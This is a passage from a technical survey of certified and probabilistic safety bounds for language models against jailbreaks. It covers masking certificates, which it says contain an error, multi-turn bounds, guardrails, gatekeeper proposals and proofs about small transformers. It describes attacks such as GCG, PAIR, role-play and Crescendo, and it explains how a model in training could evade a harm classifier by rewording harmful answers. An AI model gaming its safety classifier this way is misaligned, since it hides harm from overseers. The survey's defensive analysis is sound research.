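where y is the correct safety label. This is the ordinary loss on masked copies, similar to plain noise training for images, and it is not a worst-case bound. But it does push up the quantity that the certificate depends on. The log 2 inequality for images applies to masks too: for any prompt and any k, the share of wrong votes is at most the mean loss divided by log 2.

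Cheng and colleagues report that, with 70% of tokens kept, this reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless questions was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the original model and 74.3% with SmoothLLM. They also report that, on average, the model's decision was certified against changes to 14.6 tokens.

Let pA be the share of masks that give the winning label, pB the share that give the other label, and P the chance that a mask hides every altered token. They state that the decision cannot change if

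pA − pB > 1 − 2P

This condition is too weak. The attacker can influence only the masks that show an altered token, which are a share 1 − P of the total. In the worst case, the winning label loses that share of votes and the other label gains it, so the gap between them shrinks by 2 − 2P. The correct condition is therefore

pA − pB > 2 − 2P

Cheng and colleagues follow these steps in their proof and reach the correct condition, but then wrongly state that it matches their theorem. The version printed in the theorem is too low by 1. The same error appears in their algorithm, while a later proposition uses the correct version.

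Suppose the model refuses a harmful request under every mask, so that pA = 1 and pB = 0. With 70% of tokens kept and one token altered, P is 0.3. The printed condition requires pA − pB to exceed 0.4, and here it is 1, so the refusal seems safe. But suppose the model complies whenever it sees one particular trigger word, an example from Cheng and colleagues. If the attacker swaps that word in, 70% of the masks leave it visible, and the majority vote changes from refusing to complying.

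With two labels the gap can't exceed 1, so the correct condition can hold only if P is above one half. Certifying even one edit therefore requires hiding more than half of the tokens. The table compares the median certified radius Cheng and colleagues report, in tokens, with the largest radius their proof could support for a prompt of any length.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius |
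|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The reported radii don't fully follow from the printed condition either. The experiments keep 70% of tokens and use 100,000 masks and 99.9% confidence. With these settings, the condition allows a radius of at most 7 even when every vote agrees, but the reported average is 14.6.

The faulty condition also affected which settings looked best. Cheng and colleagues tuned the share of tokens kept and described 70% as the best balance between safety and usefulness, but the correct condition gives no certificate at that setting. This comes close to a real example of the hypothetical risk discussed earlier, that a search settles on a verifier's error. A valid certificate is possible with 10% of tokens kept, but accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was then 34.2%, compared with 68.3%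 with 90% kept.

It's also unclear how much usefulness the method preserves at 70%. The paper says it measures accuracy on harmless questions with MMLU, but it reports 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting. The drop in attack success doesn't depend on the faulty condition and may well be real, but it isn't a guarantee.

### What a count of edits leaves out

Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only a limited set of changes. Cheng and colleagues say they count insertions and deletions as edits, but their proof compares two prompts position by position, so it covers only replacements. Inserting one token at the start of a message moves every later token by one position, which could count as changing all of them. GCG strings are often about 20 tokens long, so a radius of 8 would be too small to cover them anyway.

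The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing one word turns "How do I kill a person?" into "How do I kill a process?", a common question about computers. If a model is certified to refuse the first question after any one-token edit, it must refuse the second too. Testing a model on exam questions is unlikely to reveal this problem because few of them are one word away from a harmful request.

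An attacker can paraphrase a request, changing nearly every token but not what it asks for. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes token-level attacks such as GCG, which search for tokens to add or change, from prompt-level attacks such as PAIR, in which a person or another model rewrites the whole request. A certified radius measured in tokens is much better suited to token-level attacks. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work.

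Some defences without certificates cover paraphrase better. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence that takes a vote over versions of the prompt that keep its meaning, and reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness than other defences in tests with three models and three attacks. A certificate over all paraphrases would need an exact definition of which prompts mean the same thing, and nobody has one. Fu and Wang study training on attacks that shift the word vectors directly, which is much faster than searching for new tokens and helps against both kinds of attack in practice. But they prove their robustness bound only for a simplified network that solves linear regression problems, so it guarantees nothing about a real chatbot.

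*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers certificates for changes in wording and format that keep the meaning, but only when the changes are random. These certificates are useful for a company worried about typos, but they don't cover an attacker who can deliberately choose a rare phrasing that works.

Role-play attacks wrap a request in a story, such as by asking the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. If the request stays intact, erase-and-check could in principle find it by deleting the text before and after it. But there are nearly 500 million ways to delete two separate blocks from a 330-token prompt, and the attacker can always increase that number by writing a longer story. If the story also rewords the request, no deletion recovers the original.

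An attacker can also spread a request over several turns of a conversation so that no single message looks harmful. Certificates for one prompt don't cover this, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite research in which conversational pressure raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. Bounds for whole conversations need a different method, which estimates how often a model misbehaves over a defined set of conversations.

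All of these methods also depend on the model recognizing the harmful request. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check has no guarantee for the 8% of AdvBench requests that the filter misses, even if nobody alters them. DistilBERT's perfect score is for 120 requests from the same collection as its training examples, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter detects kinds of harm that the collection doesn't include. Some requests are harmful only in context, such as a routine chemistry question from someone assembling a weapon. If the filter passes that request as written, the certificate gives no guarantee for edited versions of it.

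## Bounds on the probability that a language model misbehaves

A certificate for edits covers only prompts close to one given prompt, and most of what people type isn't close to any prompt that an engineer wrote down. Some researchers therefore bound how often a model fails on a stated distribution of prompts instead. The distribution can be any procedure that generates prompts at random. An engineer draws prompts from it, runs the model on each, and labels the answers with a harm classifier, which can be a rule, another model or a person. The number of failures then gives a bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level.

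### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a model fails with unknown probability p, and x of n independently drawn prompts produce a failure. The usual limits on p come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934. The upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of only α/2:

the sum, over k from 0 to x, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = α/2

The lower limit is the value at which x or more failures would be equally unlikely. Whatever p is, the interval between them contains it with a confidence of at least 1 − α. If there are no failures, the sum has only the term (1 − p)^n, and the upper limit is

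1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

With 1,000 clean samples and α = 0.01, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or about 0.53%. For large n the limit is roughly 5.3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about 5.3 million clean samples. At one second of computation per response, that would take 61 days on one graphics processor. A single failure would raise the limit to 1.4 in a million. Even a model that fails once in ten million responses has only a 59% chance of producing that many samples without a failure. Researchers can estimate much rarer failures by extrapolation, but without this guarantee.

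The guarantee also requires the engineer to fix the number of samples in advance and test a model that doesn't depend on them. If she keeps sampling until the result looks good, or picks the best of 50 models on the same prompts, the stated confidence is too high. Each training step produces a new model, which needs fresh samples.

Like the verified loss, the upper limit could serve as a training target, because it bounds the true failure rate on the distribution at the stated confidence. But it is calculated from a count of failures, which isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. In practice an engineer would lower the failure rate with some other training method and then check that the limit falls below a chosen threshold.

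### Writing down the distribution

The limit means little unless readers know which prompts it covers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying those prompts. The user describes possible scenarios as a graph, and a program draws random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. It then runs the model on the prompts, uses a harm classifier or other judge to assess each answer, and computes the interval.

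They applied it to two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A driving simulator rendered the scenes, with 200 samples per test. The table shows 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Test | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
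| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-VL gives incorrect and unsafe answers to the right-turn question in heavy rain at least 90% of the time. The answers were incorrect, but the road in this test is always clear, so the model's mistake was to rule out a turn it could have made. A model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "yes", and on the question about buildings by always answering "no". As with the constant image classifier, a model that ignores its input can get a good bound, even when the bound is valid. The question about stopping is a better specification because some scenes contain a barrier and others don't.

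The language can also specify whole conversations. In one example, each point in the graph is a question that seeks harmful help, and lines connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph is a conversation. A variant moves to a milder question after the model refuses and to a more direct one after it answers. Each conversation counts as a single success or failure, so the interval is calculated the same way for any number of turns.

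### Worst cases over several turns

Sampling conversations gives the failure rate for a typical path through the graph. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead aims for a worst-case bound. The attacker sees the conversation so far and, at each turn, can change a reference message by up to five characters. The allowed inputs again form a ball, with a separate ball for each turn.

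If the model stays safe in any single turn with probability at least p, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

Liu and colleagues try to improve on this by grouping conversations into a few clusters of similar text. They estimate how likely the model is to stay safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters, then multiply the probabilities along the worst route. They also define a safety margin, the distance between the current conversation and the nearest unsafe one. If each turn has at least probability β of ending safely with a fixed share of the margin left, the model stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k.

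Under their definitions, β is at most p, because a turn that ends safely with enough margin left also ends safely, and both probabilities are worst cases over the same states and edits. They say β^k is the better bound when β is greater than p, so that case never arises. For Llama 2 they estimate β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, but that gap probably reflects sampling error, since they drew only 100 samples per cluster. The clusters may not improve the bound either, because the worst state belongs to one of them, and an attacker who can steer the conversation there may be able to push the bound back to about p^k.

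The table shows their combined bound on the probability that every turn stays safe, and how often every turn stayed safe in 100 trials of a Crescendo attack, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
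| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

The observed safety rate was above the bound in every case, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover Crescendo, because it rewrites whole messages. They put the margin of error on the observed rates at five points or less, but 78 safe conversations out of 100 give a Clopper–Pearson interval from about 69% to 86%. The bounds also depend on worst cases over every state in a cluster, which 100 samples can't establish. Even if it holds, a bound of 0.55 allows up to 45% of GPT-4o's five-turn conversations to be unsafe.

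### A lower limit on harm can only condemn a model

The two ends of the interval from a sample have very different uses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute a lower limit that doesn't depend on luck in sampling. The limit is on the probability that a model, which picks its words partly at random, gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

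A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. All the possible answers form a tree, and Nazeri and colleagues' program explores part of it. When a partial answer is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops following that branch. The counted branches don't overlap, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, apart from rounding error.

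To find harmful branches quickly, the program compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It takes the difference between the two averages as a direction, then favours partial answers that are reasonably likely and whose activations point that way. A poor direction makes the bound less useful but never invalid.

Nazeri and colleagues gave this method and ordinary sampling the same budget of 1,000 tokens. The table shows the largest lower limit they found for each prompt, over ten combinations of sampling settings, and the range of the 95% upper limits from sampling.

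| Model and request | Largest lower limit | Upper limits from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for authorised use | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 25–28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8–5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2–9.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6–11.9% |

Sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limits were all zero. Its upper limits are high because the budget of 1,000 tokens is enough for only a few answers of up to 128 tokens. A dozen harmless answers would give an upper limit of 26%. The true probabilities lie somewhere in a gap of at least four orders of magnitude.

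A positive lower limit proves that a model can misbehave and gives the minimum probability that it will. If a company required a harm rate below one in ten million for the bank-robbery prompt, this result would show that Llama 3.2 3B fails the requirement. But a lower limit of zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful outputs. Phi-4's limit was zero at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and positive at higher ones.

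The same weakness makes a lower limit useless as a training target. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, half of them starting with one phrase and half with another, and the search finds only the first phrase. Training the model to avoid that phrase could move its 0.5% to a third phrase that the search also misses. The lower limit would then fall from 0.5% to zero while the true rate stayed at 1%. The adversarial loss on images has the same defect. Nazeri and colleagues suggest using the harmful answers they find for further training. That is a sensible use of the method, but a lower limit that fell afterwards wouldn't be evidence of safety.

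### When the model can learn to pass the classifier

An upper limit on harm doesn't have this defect, but every limit so far applies to what the harm classifier flags, not to harm itself. For three of their four prompts, Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms. In the Wi-Fi test, one term is the name of an ordinary networking package. Liu and colleagues use refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, but treat designing better judges as a separate problem.

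The gap matters more when the classifier also shapes the output. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model, which rates text as safe or unsafe, to check a chatbot's answer each time the chatbot completes a statement. If the rating is too poor, the program deletes the statement and the chatbot writes another. If the chatbot gets stuck, the program perturbs its stored state to produce different attempts.

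The risk of an answer is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". Kang and colleagues measure the average risk R on a set of N calibration prompts and compute an upper limit on the average over the whole distribution. One of their two formulas takes the limit b, above R, at which

R × ln(R/b) + (1 − R) × ln((1 − R)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ) ÷ N

where δ is the permitted chance of error. If R is 0.05 on 500 prompts and δ is 0.05, the limit is about 0.078. With R = 0 the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/N), a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson limit. Their other formula uses the binomial distribution, and they report the smaller result. Their theorem is worded as a guarantee for each answer, but the proof bounds only the average. An average risk of 0.05 is compatible with one answer in twenty that the guardrail rates as certainly unsafe.

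They tested the system on harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, JailbreakBench, with GCG strings attached. The models were two versions of Llama 3.1, which they list as having 8 and 13 billion parameters. Their method had lower average risk than five alternatives, and its upper limits were close to the measured averages. They also certified whole sets of system settings against a risk limit of 0.10, and every setting in the test stayed below it. To keep the guarantee valid for the whole set, they divide δ among the settings, so each one becomes harder to certify as more are tested. Using such a limit to choose between versions of a model during training would require the same correction.

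Kang and colleagues prove that, without the perturbation step, their system produces the same answers as the original chatbot would if one discarded every answer the guardrail rejects. The proof assumes that an answer with an unacceptable beginning is always unacceptable as a whole, and Nazeri and colleagues assume much the same. Harmful answers that the guardrail misses therefore remain in the system's output. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, and the guardrail rejects 90% of those and none of the harmless ones. The remaining answers are the harmless 70% and a missed 3%, so 4.1% of them are harmful. Because the guardrail accepts all of them, a thousand samples would show no failures, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would be 0.53% when the true rate is nearly eight times as high.

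The limit can be repaired by adding a term:

true harm rate ≤ share of answers flagged + share of answers that are harmful but not flagged

Someone has to measure the last share with a better judge, usually people. If they read 1,000 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, that adds another 0.53% to the bound. Getting the total down to one in a million would mean reading millions of answers, so the amount people can read limits how low the bound can go, even with more computation.

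Training makes this worse, because the missed share depends on the model. A training method can lower the flagged share by turning harmful answers into harmless ones, or by turning them into harmful answers that the classifier doesn't recognize. Both improve the score equally, and a count of missed answers from before training no longer applies. The risk is greatest for keyword lists, which a model could evade by using a synonym. None of these four studies trained a model on its own bound, so they don't show how often this would happen. Kang and colleagues list dependence on the external classifier as a limitation, since its coverage may be incomplete or biased.

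### Prompts that nobody sampled

The guarantee can also fail because the distribution of prompts is fixed in advance. A model can meet a 0.1% limit on its average failure rate and still fail every time on one prompt in a thousand. Ordinary users would rarely send that prompt, but an attacker who found it could use it every time. Repetition also helps an attacker who has no such prompt. If each answer had an independent 0.53% chance of being harmful, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer with a probability of 99.5%.

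New uses cause the same problem even without an attack. Engineers may certify a chatbot on English requests and then release it in thirty languages, or connect it to tools that no test prompt mentioned. Kang and colleagues warn that unfamiliar questions and new kinds of attack may compromise the safety of their system after release.

Their experiment probably makes the system look safer than it is, because they optimized the GCG strings against the chatbot alone, without the guardrail or the rewriting. An attacker who knew about both would search for strings that get past the whole system, as Uesato and colleagues did with an image defence. The upper limit on risk would not cover those new strings.

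If engineers train on the distribution they certify, the model may improve only on that distribution. Fresh samples don't reveal this, because they come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Widening the distribution helps, but it also makes each kind of prompt a smaller share of the total. A kind of attack that makes up one prompt in 10,000 could succeed every time and add only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

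### Limiting the worst cases on known examples

An average can hide a few bad failures, even on an agreed set of test prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses this problem for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a new task. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, and the usual remedy is to limit the average increase in loss on a set of safe answers. But if the loss rises by 10 on 4% of those answers and doesn't change on the rest, the average rises by only 0.4.

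They instead limit the share of examples that get worse by more than a threshold τ. A share is a count too, so they replace it with something that has a slope. For an example whose loss has risen by Δ, they compute

max(1 + β × (Δ − τ), 0)

where β controls the steepness. This number is never negative and is above 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ, so its average over the examples is an upper limit on the share. Training must keep the average below α. Here, unlike in the sampled bounds, gradient descent can work on the upper limit directly.

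In the main experiments, τ is 0.1, β is 10 and α is 0.05. With these values the formula simplifies to 10 × Δ when the loss has risen and zero when it hasn't, so the constraint requires the average rise, counting improvements as zero, to stay below 0.005. This limits the worst cases by the same argument as the log 2 inequality for verified loss. If the loss rose by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of the examples, those examples alone would push the average above 0.005. The method therefore controls an average, but a strict one, because improvements on easy examples can't offset rises on hard ones.

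At each step the program computes the change to the weights that would improve performance on the new task fastest. If that change would push the safety average up too quickly, the program makes the smallest correction that prevents it. This roughly doubles the time per step.

Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned the models on new tasks using 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows results for one of these tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews. It gives the share of answers to 700 held-out harmful prompts that a classifier rated as harmful.

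| Model | Original | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept each model about as harmful as it was after safety training, but two of the three were by then considerably more harmful than the original models. The effect on accuracy varied with the task. On sentiment, accuracy was within about two points of ordinary fine-tuning, but on school mathematics the smaller Qwen model reached 26.7%, compared with 63.3% under ordinary fine-tuning.

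This is the closest of these methods to certified training, but it bounds something narrower than the probability of misbehaviour. The limit covers only how likely the model is to give the listed safe answers to 5,000 fixed prompts, not what it writes by itself. The results on the held-out prompts are ordinary test results without a guarantee. The limit can also fail during training, because each step estimates the average from a small batch of examples, and Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety buffer to allow for this. In future, they would like to apply the constraint to a reward model's scores of the model's own answers. The guarantee would then apply to those answers, but it would depend on another learned judge.

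### A bound that survives manipulation

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows what a bound needs if the party under test will try to lower the score. It studies recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts people see, in the context of British and European online-safety rules, under which numerical scores increasingly count as evidence of compliance. A platform can often show the same harmful post with a different caption, thumbnail or wording. If a classifier gives one version a lower score, the platform can show that version and improve its result without reducing harm.

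Their repair is to have the auditor publish groups of versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. Switching between versions then changes nothing. The repair also yields an upper limit on harm:

share of harmful posts shown ≤ average score ÷ c + e

Here c is the lowest score of any harmful group, and e allows for labelling errors. In the example, every harmful group scores at least 0.85 and the platform must keep its average score at or below 0.20. Each harmful post adds at least 0.85 to the total, so harmful posts can make up at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or 23.5%, of what people see. Without the repair, the lowest-scoring version of a harmful post scores 0.10, so the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 200%, which does not restrict the share of harmful posts.

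The inequality holds for every choice the platform could make, unlike a Clopper–Pearson limit, which holds only for the model that produced the samples. The allowance e must also hold for every choice, so an average error rate for the labels isn't enough. If labellers miss 2% of harmful versions, the platform could show only those.

Burnat and Davidson tested the repair only on invented catalogues of posts. They do not consider platforms that create new versions outside the published groups or bargain with the regulator over what the groups should be. The repair can also penalize harmless content, because one badly scored version raises the score of its whole group.

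Much like the platform, a language model in training can shift probability from one wording to another until the classifier no longer flags its answers. The same repair would give each answer the worst score of any answer with the same meaning. An auditor can list the versions of each post in a catalogue, but a model can write almost anything, so someone would need to list every paraphrase of every harmful answer. Training would favour any harmful wording missing from the list.

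## Proposals to train against verified or estimated worst cases

The bounds in the previous section apply to what a model writes, but much of the harm people fear happens later, when a person or a machine acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding the consequences instead. The paper reports no experiments, so the case for the proposal rests on its reasoning.

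### A guarantee about consequences

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. One example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the system checks whether each sequence's risk stays below a conservative limit.

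Robustness certificates for image classifiers are a special case because they require almost no model of the environment. The norm ball already defines every change to the input that the certificate must cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5, and a sound upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, and it requires a test that can measure how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't covered.

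People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring a proof that covers all of them. The size of this set matters in the same way as the radius of a norm ball. A small set leaves out real behaviour, and a very large one rules out useful outputs, such as a chatbot's instructions for sharpening a knife, because a reader might use the knife to hurt someone.

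### Filtering outputs and training on proofs

The scheme works mainly as a filter, and it doesn't depend on how engineers trained the AI system:

1. The system proposes an action or a plan.
2. The verifier tries to prove that the plan meets the specification in the world model.
3. If the proof succeeds, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler, trusted backup controller takes over.
4. A monitor compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree.

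Checking a plan can be much easier than checking the network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well. Engineers can also make verification easier by approving the system for only a short period at a time.

Engineers could also train on the verifier's results. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes rewarding a model for code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program checks. He expects this reward to be much harder to cheat than a set of test cases, because the proof must cover every case.

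Another approach trains the certificate itself. For a control system, the certificate can be a function that assigns an energy-like number to every state. If that number always falls until the system settles, the system is stable. One program trains a network to represent the function while another searches for states where the number doesn't fall, which become new training examples.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that optimization pressure eventually stops. Suppose B is a proved upper bound on the probability of harm and the permitted limit is 0.1%. A loss of max(B − 0.001, 0) falls to zero once B is 0.1% or less, and training then stops changing the system to satisfy the verifier.

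Until that point, the pressure can push the system towards flaws in the specification. They warn that Goodhart's law applies to any stand-in for harm. The law also applies to the world model. If the model leaves out a side effect, the verifier will approve plans that cause it, and a system that searches widely for good plans may find them. A learned world model carries a risk like that of the image generators that define learned perturbation sets, because the proof covers only what the model can represent.

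### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple was the first director of a £59 million programme to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. ARIA planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain. By April 2025 it had selected nine teams to develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

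In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so a specialist team had become less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems, although the first-phase projects will run to completion. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann also attributes the change to early international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

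The applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Most of the guarantees would be about things AI builds, though some would be about AI's own behavior, as in a project on containing AI agents.

The programme has not yet shown that a gatekeeper works. In ARIA's featured example, a project on medicine supply chains, the team prepared for a guarantee by interviewing more than 80 professionals, building mathematical models of supply processes and identifying promising uses. The evidence for the new direction is stronger but comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Ammann reports that its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. People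 wrote most proofs of this kind by hand, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system, but ARIA is betting that AI can change that.

### Objections to proofs about the physical world

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to prove things from. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a molecule harmless would require knowing what everything in the human body does, which he estimates would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

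Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They also acknowledge that "harm" is vague, so people can disagree about whether a particular outcome is harmful. They give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe in the model for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This is a sensible way to weaken a guarantee, but the bound falls quickly as n grows. With ε at 0.1%, it is 37% after 1,000 steps. Nobody can prove that the error probability stays within ε either, and it must do so for whichever plan the system picks, not just on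 average.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But that model could be buried inside a network where no verifier can use it. An attacker's model needs to be right only about the plan the attacker chooses, while a verifier's model must be right about every plan the verifier approves. But the verifier can reject any plan it doesn't understand, though this means rejecting many harmless ones.

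Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best argument, because a regulator can inspect a written assumption but can easily miss one hidden in a choice of test prompts. Writing the assumptions down doesn't make the resulting probability correct, however. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had not covered.

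These objections are weaker for narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that provably reject logins without the right credentials, or DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. The synthesizer specification avoids the need to define harm, but gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software, but objects to treating it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who build only such tools would fall behind those who build general systems. The same objection applies to much of ARIA's new direction, since a secure firewall limits the damage an AI system can do but guarantees little about what the system will try.

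### How long a proof about a transformer must be

Another way to get a guarantee is to understand how a network works well enough to prove something about it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a program that extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. His team could then prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted code, not the network, so engineers would have to use the code in place of the network to get the guarantee.

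In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small single-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers left the trained networks unchanged and worked out how they found the answer. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to most.

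They used this explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

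The second proof relies on a theorem that if one of these one-layer networks is right on certain simpler inputs, made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must be right on the full input. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers proved accuracy by under five points, while the next 16-fold cut lowers it by another 25 points.

The correction in the last two rows addresses the same error that kept interval bounds from certifying network A. Two terms depend on the same number, and taking each term's worst case separately allows that number to have two different values at once. Gross and colleagues moved most of the shared dependence into one of the terms. This doubled the proved accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

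Some parts of the network have no pattern that anyone can describe, so the proof has to assume they do the most damage possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. They expect this problem to be general, because there may be no short explanation for why random errors in a network mostly cancel. Errors can build up in more places in deeper networks, so these results give little reason to expect short proofs for a large language model.

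The bound holds for any weights in a network of this type, so in principle engineers could train on it. Gross and colleagues didn't try this, but they found the bound was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in their explanation. Training on the bound would therefore probably favour networks that follow the pattern, much as interval training favours networks that are easy to analyse with intervals.

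*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, where a better explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

### Estimating what sampling can't find

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is usually about 1, while the worst case is 100. Assuming the errors are unrelated gives a much more realistic estimate, but it is no longer a bound.

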